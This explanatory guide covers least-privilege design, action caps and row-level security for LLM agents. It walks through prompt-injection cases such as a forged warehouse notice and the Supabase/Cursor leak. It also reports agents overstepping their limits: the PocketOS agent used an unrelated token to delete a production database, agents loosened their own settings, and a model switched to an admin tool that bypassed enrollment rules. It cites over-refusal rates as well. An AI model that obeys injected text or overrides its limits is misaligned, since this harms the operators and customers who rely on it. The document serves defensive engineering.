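# Action caps and least-privilege design for language model agents with database and tool access

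## What action caps and least privilege are, and why agents need them

An action cap is a fixed limit on how much an AI agent may read, change or spend, and software outside the agent's language model enforces it. For example, a cap might stop any single operation from changing more than five records, or stop the day's refunds at a set total. Least privilege is an older principle of computer security that a program or user should have only the permissions its job needs. Agents need both because they read text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and customer complaints, and that text can make an agent act against the company running it. Developers can make this harder but cannot yet prevent it entirely, so much of the work is limiting in advance how much harm a manipulated agent could do.

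### From text to tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as software that can search a database, send an email or issue a refund, and lets it choose which tools to call to carry out a task. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, then carries out the request.

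Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop in which a model uses tools. The developer's program sends the model a message and a list of available tools. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, and its sample tools include account lookups and refunds. The model's tool calls therefore always go through an ordinary program before they affect any data, and that program can enforce limits.

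The online shop in this example is invented, as are all the figures. Its support agent reads customer tickets and has three separate tools, for looking up customers, changing orders and issuing refunds. All three connect to a database of 200,000 customer records, and the agent makes at most 10 calls a minute. On most days its work is routine, such as finding a customer, correcting a house number or refunding a broken mug.

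### One ticket, followed to the database

Suppose a customer sends a support ticket about a late parcel. Below the complaint, they add a paragraph written like a notice from the shop's warehouse, claiming that a depot has moved and that every order needs a new delivery address before support staff may answer any tickets.

1. The shop's program puts the ticket into the model's input, beside the shop's own instructions and the list of tools.
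2. The model produces a tool call. It names the order-changing tool, with a filter that matches every order and the attacker's address as the new value.
3. The program checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types. They do.
4. The program turns the call into a database statement and sends it under the agent's account. That account has permission to update orders, so the database updates the orders of all 200,000 customers.
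5. The number of changed rows goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the customer a courteous reply about the parcel.

Nobody broke in. The attacker had no password, and every piece of ordinary software did exactly what its programmers intended.

Security researchers have built working attacks of this sort. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes one by the firm General Analysis, in which a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through a role that bypasses the rules on which rows a user may see, and one of the tickets contains instructions to fetch private data and write it into a field that the attacker can read. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from Supabase, which hosts such databases, gives the same account. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*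 reports a test in which researchers got an agent to disclose several customers' records, including card details, and to let someone book a free holiday. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes attacks that needed only the agents' own approved tools, against a ticket-sorting agent and a read-only database. These are staged demonstrations, some of them by firms that sell security products, and they show that the attacks work but provide little evidence of how often anyone attempts them.

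### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The false warehouse notice is a prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent reading it act against the wishes of the people it works for. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance misleads people. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text as data, which the engine never runs as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

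David C prefers to compare the agent to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's short note *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, and the company kept its billing file there too. When one user supplied the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the billing data with debugging output.

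The user could not have done this directly. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. He proposed that the user give the compiler a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so that the user's request could use only the user's own authority. The support agent is in a similar position to the compiler because it holds the shop's authority over the database and takes instructions from whatever customers write. But Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no such lines, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

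### Why filters and training are not enough

Developers can mark outside text as data, run a filter for suspicious phrases, or train a model to prefer its operator's instructions. David C recommends some of these measures and expects them to lower the odds of a successful attack. Filtering is the weakest of them, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which depends on the input and its context. Their example is a monitor that correctly refuses 99 percent of the time. Attackers can try repeatedly, however. If each injected ticket had a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 tickets worked would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.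 Real attackers also learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably understates the risk.

The measured rates are often far above 1 percent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports sandbox tests of 27 models, using injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the forbidden call in 19 percent of trials, and the 12 cheaper models, the sort a company might choose for high-volume support work, did so in 60 percent. Rates ranged from zero for one flagship to 100 percent for some of the cheaper models. They also depended on the injection's wording. One model, glm-4.7, went from 28 percent under a crude injection to 100 percent when the attacker tied the same request to the user's task. Newer models may well do better, but even a score of zero covers only the attacks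 that were tested.

### Least privilege, and what a cap adds to it

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Least privilege is useful for language models, whose failures are hard to predict, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how a program will go wrong.

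But in practice, engineers usually define privileges by type of access. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading or writing. Database permissions still work this way. An administrator can let an account read one table and update another, but the grant usually doesn't limit how many records the account can change. The permission that lets the shop's agent correct one customer's address therefore also lets it overwrite 200,000 customers' addresses.

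The 1975 paper does contain an example that comes close to a limit on quantity. An airline may let a reservation clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but still want to stop the clerk from printing the full passenger list. Looking up one passenger and listing every passenger are both reading, but they differ in how much the clerk reads.

An action cap is a numeric limit on what an agent may do. A per-call cap applies to each tool call separately, such as at most five records changed. A budget applies to a running total, over a session or a day, for one agent or a group of them. Budgets matter because, as Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, harm to and through agents can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent was authorized to take. Whether a cap counts as part of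 least privilege or an addition to it matters little, but designers should remove unneeded tools before setting caps. If the support agent's job never includes refunds, the shop should take the refund tool away rather than cap it.

Agents also overreach when no attacker is involved. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and a database, and a pilot in which off-the-shelf coding assistants wrote the queries. One harmless task was to list a department's receipts of 1,000 or more and to count the department's receipts. The agent first tried to count the rows and then list all of them, sorted by amount, which an ordinary query permission would allow. When the gateway refused, the agent needed one more step but still got the right answer, without seeing the rows that the task did not require. The pilot was small, at 36 runs, but it suggests that agents take more than they need partly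 because a query for everything is the easiest to write.

### Why the limit cannot live in the prompt

The easiest way to limit the support agent would be to instruct it never to change more than five orders at once. The model would usually comply, but the instruction wouldn't enforce the limit. It is text in the model's input, like the customer's ticket, and the model's response depends on both.

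Developers write many such requests. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rules in these files are plain language that the model must interpret, whereas Claude Code's built-in controls block an action before it happens. Yan found that only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules extracted in the study had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. Developers can't tell from the file which rules have one. In long sessions, the rules may also be lost. When a conversation outgrows the model's input, the surrounding software often condenses the older parts, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test suite on which condensing kept an average of 17 percent of the user's constraints.

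*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a written prohibition with an enforced one. Its agent had a tool for editing its own settings, including six that set its limits, such as where it could write files and who could send it messages. The users' requests were ordinary and contained no prompt injection. With no protection, the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, loosened a limit in response to 25 of 72 requests, generally because this was the shortest way to do what the user wanted.

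Hossain and Mahmud then tried prohibitions in the prompt. When a prohibition listed the six settings by name, 0 of 36 requests that used those names got through, compared with 17 of 36 without a prohibition. The same prohibition had no measurable effect on requests that only described a goal, where 10 of 36 got through with it and 8 without it. A prohibition that described the forbidden effects showed the opposite pattern, and some requests still got through when the two were combined. Finally, they put a check in the tool. Across 167 cases on two models, the models attempted a forbidden change in 65, and the tool saved none of these changes.

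That zero follows from the code, as Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge, and the sample of request wordings is small. The check also guarded only one tool, so an agent with a command line could have edited the settings file directly. Still, the leaks in the prompt arms are what one would expect if the model compared the prohibition with the wording of the request rather than the consequences of the call.

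The software that makes such a check is called an enforcement point. It sits between the model and the resource and allows or refuses each call. Two of the 1975 principles describe what it must do. Every access must go through the check (complete mediation), and the check must refuse whatever nobody has explicitly allowed (fail-safe defaults). A developer's framework may not supply an enforcement point. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools, and found that all three control which tools an agent can call, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default path changed the payout account to an attacker's. An enforcement point refused the identical call because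 the account was not on the operator's allowlist.

The operator must supply the list. If the model could write or extend it, the injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the list. Enforcement points are software and have bugs too. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because a naive comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. A programmer can find and fix a fault like that and test the fix, but nobody can do the same for a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

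If an enforcement point in front of the invented shop's database caps each call at five orders, the call prompted by the warehouse notice fails because its filter matches far more than five. The cap does not stop the notice from misleading the model, which may well try again with a narrower filter. At 10 calls a minute, the model could still send 50 orders a minute to the attacker's address.

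## Working out the worst a manipulated agent could do

Whether 50 misdirected orders a minute is tolerable depends on how long the attack runs and what else the agent can reach. Any cap is a guess until the designer has estimated the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage that could result if an attacker fully controlled its calls. This estimate deliberately leaves out the odds of a successful attack, because nobody can estimate them well. The best-known attacks are still demonstrations, but *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security firm Sophos, cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32 percent rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Like David C, McKerchar advises designers to assume that attackers will get through.

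The estimate takes four steps:

1. List every tool, credential and data store within the agent's reach.
2. Beside each one, write down the most harmful single call it accepts.
3. Multiply that harm by the number of calls the agent can make before someone notices and stops it.
4. Look for entries that do more harm together than separately.

The arithmetic is simple. Mistakes are most likely in the first step, listing the agent's permissions, because people tend to list what they meant to grant instead of what the agent actually has.

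### Declared and effective authority

Security researchers distinguish "permission" from "authority", though the words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Karp (2026) gives a database example in a mailing-list exchange on the two words. A user who may invoke a service has permission to invoke it. If the service updates a database in response, the user also has the authority to make that update. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, credit the distinction to Mark Miller and propose formal definitions, with separate bounds on what is possible now and what is possible eventually. The eventual bound matters a great deal for agents, because an agent that can read files may come across a password that nobody gave it.

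The damage a manipulated agent could do, or its blast radius, depends on its effective authority, which is everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials it finds or that its tools hold. Its declared authority covers only the permissions that someone deliberately granted.

Even where no agent is involved, accounts and automated workflows often have far more permissions than they use or need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. According to the same paper, excess permissions persist because their holders mostly never use them. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle may well use them.

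### The PocketOS incident

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither account mentions an attacker.

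The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. This required an API token, a string of characters that Railway uses to check who authorized a request. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.

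The agent then sent a single "volumeDelete" request with the identifier of the volume that held the production data. Railway's interface carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such statements from patterns in text, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it sent the request.

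The backups appeared to have been deleted too. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and it lists the consequence among the caveats on its *Backups* documentation page: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental firms for their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

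On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* instead reports that the last few months' data could not be fully recovered, which fits Crane's first post but not the later announcement. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour. Crane had waited 30 hours, so that hour must have started when the chief executive stepped in.

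Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the old interface the agent called only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer. If so, the data were never beyond recovery, though Crane had no way of knowing it. Other customers shouldn't count on the same rescue. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same help, and the answer was that this was a very different scenario from the deletion of a whole volume. A worst-case estimate should therefore leave out any recovery that the operator hasn't arranged and tried. (Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions like the one at PocketOS.)

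They also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and that narrower kinds existed, although the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway is right about environments, since a version of its *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment. But Crane seems to be right about operations. The same page offers no token for domains alone, and when a forum user called mariocodesforfun asked about read-only access, the reply was that tokens inherit the user's access. If the domains belonged to live services, as seems likely, even a project token would have had to cover production, and nothing in the documentation suggests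 that its limits would have prevented someone from using it to delete a volume there.

### Filling in the inventory

An inventory line for the token would have exposed the problem. The token was for managing domains, but its most harmful call could delete the production volume, and a single call was enough. A second line, for the volume, would have recorded that the backups were stored inside it. Railway's documentation had the information needed for both lines. But Crane did not know what the token could do, so an inventory written from memory would have described it as a token for domains.

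Whoever lists what a manipulated agent could do should search every file and setting the agent can read for credentials, rather than ask colleagues which ones exist. They should then check the provider's documentation, or try each credential on a test account, to find out what it gives access to, because its label describes only its intended use.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case similar to PocketOS. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read the variables stored on the whole computer instead and leaked live passwords. Listing only the assistant's tools would have missed those passwords.

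For the tools themselves, a name is too little to go on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which designers must define least privilege, and three of them make useful columns in an inventory:

- the arguments a call may contain, such as a recipient, a query or an amount
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- what authority the agent can pass on to another agent

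If the agent has memory that lasts between sessions, that memory counts as one of its data stores. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every later session, so an attack through memory can continue long after the agent has closed the original ticket.

### The support agent without caps

The second and third steps come down to a short formula. Let h be the harm done by the most harmful call a tool accepts, r the number of calls the agent can make per minute, T the number of minutes before someone notices and stops it, and S everything there is to lose through that tool. Then:

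damage ≤ the smaller of S and h × r × T

Suppose that nobody watches the invented shop's support agent for 10 hours overnight, which at 10 calls a minute allows 6,000 calls, and that its refund tool will return the full price of any order, up to $500. With no caps in place, the inventory looks like this (all figures invented):

| Tool | Most harmful call | Harm from one call | Harm in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
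| Customer lookup | A search with no filter | 200,000 records exposed | 200,000 records exposed |
| Order changes | An update that matches every order | All orders changed | All orders changed |
| Refunds | A full refund of a $500 order | $500 | $3 million, if enough orders are that large |

Halving the rate limit on refunds halves the overnight loss, but even a limit of one lookup a day would not reduce the damage from lookups, because a single unrestricted call exposes all 200,000 records. In the formula, h equals S for lookups, so the damage reaches its maximum on the first call.

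If the lookup tool returned only one record per call, the same rate limit would keep the overnight loss to 6,000 records, and copying the whole database would take almost 14 days. A rate limit on calls is therefore useful only when a per-call cap keeps each call small.

With some models and programs, 200,000 records may overflow the model's input, which would keep an attacker from getting them all. But nobody chose that limit as a safeguard, and the next upgrade could remove it. It also does nothing to limit order changes, because the database returns only a count of the rows it changed.

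Railway also had a rate limit, which its documentation gave as 1,000 requests an hour before the incident. According to Railway's *Public API*, the current limits run from 100 requests an hour for free customers to 10,000 on its Pro plan. None of these limits would have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took only one request.

T is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, and it differs by type of harm. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. Theft is harder to notice because the original data stay where they were. Udinmwen describes production passwords and HR tokens leaking through an assistant that read entire configuration files across 10 sessions. If there is no definite way to notice a leak, the safe assumption is that the attacker has time to copy everything.

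### Combinations and the lethal trifecta

Actions that look tolerable separately can do more harm together. If the support agent redirects an order to an attacker's address and then refunds it, the shop loses both the goods and the money.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known combination. An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world is open to data theft through prompt injection. The support agent has all three capabilities, since it can look up any customer, reads strangers' tickets and writes replies. An attacker can steal another customer's address by submitting a ticket that persuades the agent to include it in the reply.

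The route by which data could leave is often hard to spot in an inventory of tools. A tool that can request a web page can leak stolen data by including it in the address, and Willison points out that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can do the same. Sometimes one tool supplies all three ingredients: untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. In an attack on GitHub's official connector for agents, the connector could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could propose code changes in a way that exposed the private material. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a similar problem with credentials, in which an agent's token also gives access to every other repository and an injected instruction exploits this. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the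 route out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

The trifecta covers only theft. The false warehouse notice from the shop's ticket does its damage without any data leaving. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this case as well. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
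- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session: (A) it processes untrusted input, (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run on its own, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker could hijack with a spam message. The developer can let it read only emails from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment with no real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft (restricting C). An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the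 web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it also means that few useful agents will lack B.

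The support agent has all three properties, and the shop can't remove A because the agent's job is to read strangers' tickets. The shop therefore has to limit B or C, or add human oversight. The rule doesn't distinguish between an agent that can change one order and an agent that can change every order, since both have property C, so the shop still needs the quantities in the inventory to decide how strict the limits should be.

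The PocketOS agent would probably have satisfied Meta's rule. If it read only the company's own code and files, it had B and C but not A, much like the internal coding agent that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable design. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and PocketOS was harmed by both.

### When the combination runs through a second agent

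Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses harm that one agent can cause through another. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, or to write something that a more powerful agent later reads.

Parisel's remedy is to map which agents can influence which others. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the permissions involved are far enough apart in the organization. To measure that distance, Parisel draws the organization as a tree. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. Two resources that share only the company as a whole (D = 0) are 1/2 apart, and two in the same department one level down (D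 = 1) are 1/8 apart. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. The company sets the threshold above which an arrow counts. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

This is a screening method, and Parisel cautions that an arrow does not prove that one agent can command another. The distance also does not measure damage. Reading a table and wiping it are at distance zero from each other because both act on the same resource. The map can add entries that the inventory would otherwise lack.

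Suppose the invented shop adds a second agent, which reads the delivery notes on orders and books couriers. The support agent can write those notes, so text from a stranger's ticket can reach the second agent in a delivery note. The support agent's inventory then needs a line for the courier account, even though the support agent has no tool for booking couriers.

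## Cutting back the data and tools the agent can reach

The invented shop's support agent can search every customer and change every order in a single call, but it never needs to do either to answer tickets. The shop should remove such powers before it caps the rest, because nobody has to set or monitor a limit on something the agent can't do. The database can enforce most of these restrictions itself, regardless of what text the model has read.

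### Read-only access and a separate database role

Agents that only answer questions have no reason to write to a database, but developers have sometimes relied on the prompt to stop them. *A System and Benchmark for LLM-based Q&A on Heterogeneous Data* (2024) prints the prompt for an agent that writes its own SQL queries. The prompt includes a capitalized "DO NOT" against statements that change data. A read-only account makes this warning unnecessary because the database rejects such statements.

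Read-only access keeps an agent from damaging data but not from leaking it. Supabase's connector has settings that limit an agent to one project or to certain groups of tools. It also has a read-only mode, but Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. The Cursor attack that Willison describes relied on writing secrets into a support ticket, which read-only access would have blocked. But an agent that also writes replies to customers could leak the secrets in those replies.

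The support agent needs write access to the database because it corrects addresses. It should have its own database role, which is an account with its own list of permissions. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and an explicit purpose. With a separate role, the shop can also see in its logs which changes the agent made, and can lock the agent out without locking out the staff.

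AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* suggests starting the role with no permissions and adding those that each task needs, using logs of past use as a guide. Agents often read more than a task requires, so a policy based on these logs would continue to allow unnecessary access. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, which limits what the agent can do even if someone later loosens its own policy.

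### Hiding columns and filtering rows

A view is a stored query that the database presents as if it were a table. The shop could create a view of its customers that leaves out phone numbers and dates of birth, then let the agent read the view but not the table behind it. An attacker can't extract a column that the agent can't read, but can sometimes work out a hidden value from visible ones. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked.

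Hiding columns still leaves 200,000 names and addresses in view. Row-level security reduces the number of rows by attaching a condition to a table, so that a query returns only the rows that meet it. Here is a short version for the shop in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database (all names and data invented):

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN NOBYPASSRLS;

GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, item, status, delivery_address)
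  ON orders TO support_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (delivery_address) ON orders TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR ALL TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::integer);
```

The two grants let the agent's role read five columns of the orders table and change one. It can't delete orders or read any other table. The policy then limits the role to orders whose customer number matches a setting named "app.customer_id". The shop's program fills in that setting before each query, using the login of the customer who sent the ticket, so neither the model nor the ticket supplies the number.

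Suppose customer 1001 has sent a ticket, and the agent looks up that customer's orders and then customer 1002's:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '1001';

SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 1001;
  id   | item | status
-------+------+---------
 70012 | mug  | shipped
(1 row)

SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 1002;
 id | item | status
----+------+--------
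(0 rows)

COMMIT;
```

Customer 1002 does have orders, but the agent's role can't read them. The policy also covers updates. The false warehouse notice prompted an update that matched every order in the shop. Under the policy, that update would change only the orders of whoever sent the ticket. If the attacker sent it from their own account, they would redirect only their own parcels.

Connecting the agent through the wrong database account can silently disable this protection. PostgreSQL lets superusers and roles with the "BYPASSRLS" attribute skip row policies, and table owners normally skip them too, so a shop that connects its agent through the account that created the tables gets no protection. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent's role bypassed the row policies. Supabase objects that its connector was operating at a higher privilege, not "bypassing" row-level security, but the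 attacker could read the data either way.

Policies also have no effect until someone enables row security on the table, and Tessl's *Row Level Security* warns that the database gives no sign that they are inactive. Adding a policy can widen access, because a row normally needs to satisfy only one of the ordinary "permissive" policies, as CedarDB's *Policies (Row Level Security)* explains. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying table with the view owner's rights, so it can reveal rows that the policy would have hidden from the agent. PostgreSQL 15 added the "security_invoker" option, which makes a view use the caller's rights instead.

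The empty result makes the agent less useful because the agent can't distinguish an order that doesn't exist from one it isn't allowed to see. It may tell a worried customer that their order was never placed. The program can reduce the confusion by returning a message such as "no such order on this account".

### The customer's identity or a shared account

The row policy works because each query carries the customer's identity. Many agents instead use one shared service account, which needs access to any data a customer might ask about. An attacker can then use a ticket to request anyone's data. Passing on the customer's identity limits each request to that customer's own authority, which is close to the remedy Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem.

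AWS recommends putting broad limits on the account the software runs under, limits for a single operation on the temporary credentials for that operation, and limits that depend on the customer on the customer's identity. In an example Microsoft describes, which uses a template developed with help from the identity company Curity, a server takes the customer number and region from a signed-in user's token and filters its data by them. The agent can therefore see only that customer's stocks, whatever it does.

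Some agents, such as one that sorts the whole ticket queue overnight, don't act for a particular customer. No user's identity narrows such an agent's access, so the shop has to keep its standing permissions small. Compass Security describes three ways for Microsoft's agent identities to get access: on the agent's own authority, on behalf of a user, or through a user account that belongs to the agent. It also notes that the login credentials sit in a "blueprint" that several agents may share, so anyone who steals them may gain control of all those agents. Each blueprint therefore needs its own entry in the inventory.

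Passing on the customer's identity doesn't protect customers from text that other people put in their records. If a marketplace seller can attach a note to an order, the seller can write an injection there and wait for the customer to contact support. The agent then reads the note while acting with that customer's authority.

### Short-lived credentials

AWS recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. If Railway had issued its token on those terms, it would almost certainly have expired before the PocketOS agent found it in an unrelated file. Expiry helps mainly with credentials that are left lying around or stolen. It does little against a manipulated agent that is still running, because the agent's program fetches a new credential when the old one expires, and an attack may take only seconds. AWS also suggests making credentials work only from approved networks,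 which stops an outsider from using a stolen one but doesn't stop the agent itself.

### Free-form SQL or narrow tools

A free-form SQL tool runs whatever statement the model writes, which makes it very useful for analysis. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes agents that choose which tables to query, inspect the results and rewrite their queries until they can answer the question. A shop manager could ask which warehouse sent out the most broken mugs last month and get an answer without waiting for a programmer, even if nobody had anticipated the question.

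But the row policy above fails if the model can write its own SQL. Any PostgreSQL user can change a setting like "app.customer_id", so instructions injected into a ticket could lead the model to set it to 1002 and read customer 1002's orders. A read-only role wouldn't prevent this, because the model can change the setting by calling a function inside an ordinary query. The policy is reliable only if the shop's program writes the SQL, or if the customer's identity comes from something the model can't change.

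A narrow tool performs one operation. For example, a tool that changes the address on an order takes an order number and an address, and the program writes the SQL. The model can't use it to change every order at once because the tool has no argument for a filter. This reduces the harm from one call in the damage formula to a single misdirected order.

*Querying Databases with Function Calling* (2025) tests a design between these two, in which the model fills in the fields of a structured query instead of writing SQL. Several of the eight models tested used it very effectively. The program can check each field separately, but a query with no filter can still return every row the database role can read.

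| Tool | What the model supplies | Most harmful single call | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form SQL | A complete statement | Anything the role permits | Very little within the role's permissions |
| Structured query | A table, filters and other set fields | Reading every row the role can see | Questions that don't fit the fields |
| "Change the address on this order" | An order number and an address | One misdirected order | Everything except address changes |

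Telling the model which data it may use doesn't make free-form SQL safe. Fei and Yang tested this on 53 databases and 21,502 pairings of a question with a user's role. The prompt listed the columns and operations allowed for that role, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse. GPT-5 violated the policy in 2.6 percent of cases on the easiest of three question sets and 17.8 percent on the hardest. For Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model specialized in SQL, the figures were 49 and 82 percent. Violations became more common as questions required more tables. Some models worked out the rules correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a query that broke them.

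Newer models may do better, but the database should enforce the policy in any case. Fei and Yang agree, but they are concerned about what happens after the database rejects a query. In one of their examples, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest sales per employee. The obvious query uses employee data that the analyst may not read, so the database rejects it and the analyst gets no answer. Models can also be too cautious. On the hardest set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused permitted requests in 8.6 percent of all cases.

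Narrow tools are the better choice for the support agent because it reads strangers' text and handles the same few kinds of request. The manager's analysis agent can keep free-form SQL if it works on an anonymized copy of the data. Supabase recommends using such a copy instead of connecting agents to production databases.

### What agents choose when both tools work

If the shop kept both narrow tools for everyday tickets and a SQL tool for the rare ones, it would depend on the model to choose a narrow tool whenever that was enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this choice with a benchmark named ToolPrivBench.

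Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which can complete the task. Each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, while the higher-privilege tools work immediately. In one scenario, the task is to enroll a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B tried the normal advising system, which returned a "momentarily unreachable" error with an instruction to retry. The model then switched to an administrative tool that bypassed every enrollment rule.

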